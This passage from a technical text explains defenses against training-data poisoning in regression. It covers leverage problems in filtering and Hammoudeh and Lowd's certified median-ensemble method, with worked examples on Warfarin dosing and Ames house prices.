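|---|---|---|---|
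| 10% | 0.15σ | 0.25σ | 0.14σ |
| 20% | 0.30σ | 0.62σ | 0.27σ |
| 30% | 0.45σ | 1.00σ | 0.41σ |
| 40% | 0.60σ | 1.34σ | 0.55σ |

The narrow limit removes every poisoned point here, along with about 60% of the clean points. The method avoids the harm that trimming does, but the error hardly improves because only the clean points close to the shifted mean remain.

The uncertainty term does not help against leverage either. With a weak prior, τ² is approximately s²(1 + h), so the interval is wider where a point's leverage h is high. The usual correction for leverage makes the test stricter there instead. In the six-point example with the poison at x = 20, a symmetric limit of 0.5τ would keep the poison and reject the clean points at x = 0, 3 and 4.

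### Limiting the damage without finding the poisons

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, do not try to identify poisons. Their simplest method for general models splits the training data into an odd number T of separate parts, trains one model on each, and predicts the median of the T outputs. A fixed function of each record determines which part it goes in, so adding or deleting one record changes only one model.

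Suppose the defender wants to be sure that a prediction stays at or below some limit, and m of the T models currently predict a value within it. The median stays within the limit as long as more than half the models do. In the worst case, each change to the training data pushes one model over, so the guarantee holds for up to

R = m − (T + 1)/2

added or deleted records. For a lower limit, the same calculation works in reverse, and for a range, the defender takes the smaller of the two values of R.

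In their example, five models predict 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the limit is 5.4. Four predictions are within it, so R = 4 − 3 = 1. If an attacker corrupts the model that predicted 2 so that it predicts 100, the median rises from 4 to 5, which is still within the limit. If the attacker also corrupts the model that predicted 3, the median becomes 6, which is above the limit.

This guarantee assumes only that the attacker has changed no more than R records, and nothing about the noise, the features, the type of model or the attacker's knowledge. It applies to each prediction separately, whereas TRIM's theorem bounds an average error over some of the clean training points.

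R can be small compared with the dataset. If a defender splits the records of 5,700 Warfarin patients into 101 parts, trains a model on each, and 90 models predict a dose within the limit, R is 39. That is 0.7% of the records, and fewer than the almost 100 that an average contributor supplied. The defender could instead train one model per contributor. If 50 of the 59 models then predict a dose within the limit, the guarantee covers 20 dishonest contributors, who would supply about a third of the data. This works only if no contributor can submit records under another's name.

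The ensembles lose accuracy because each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured certified accuracy, the share of test cases for which the prediction is guaranteed to stay close to the true value after a given number of changes. For house prices, close meant within 15%. With the largest number of parts they tried, the ensembles' best certified accuracy was up to 28% lower than the ordinary accuracy of a model trained on all the data.

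On house prices from Ames, Iowa, a variant that takes the median price of the nearest neighbours certified 30% of predictions against changes to 4% of the training set. On the same data, an ensemble with overlapping parts certified 50% of predictions against changes to 1%. However, part of that robustness came from checking how the ensemble's models responded to deleted records. The check does not cover added records, so the 50% figure is not a guarantee against an attacker who inserts poisoned ones.

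This defense also works poorly for rare groups. If ten of 1,000 patients carry a variant and the defender splits the data into 101 parts, at most ten of the models are trained on data from a carrier. The other 91 or more determine the median, so carriers get roughly the dose that suits everyone else. That dose could be wrong for them, even though an attacker would find the prediction very hard to change.
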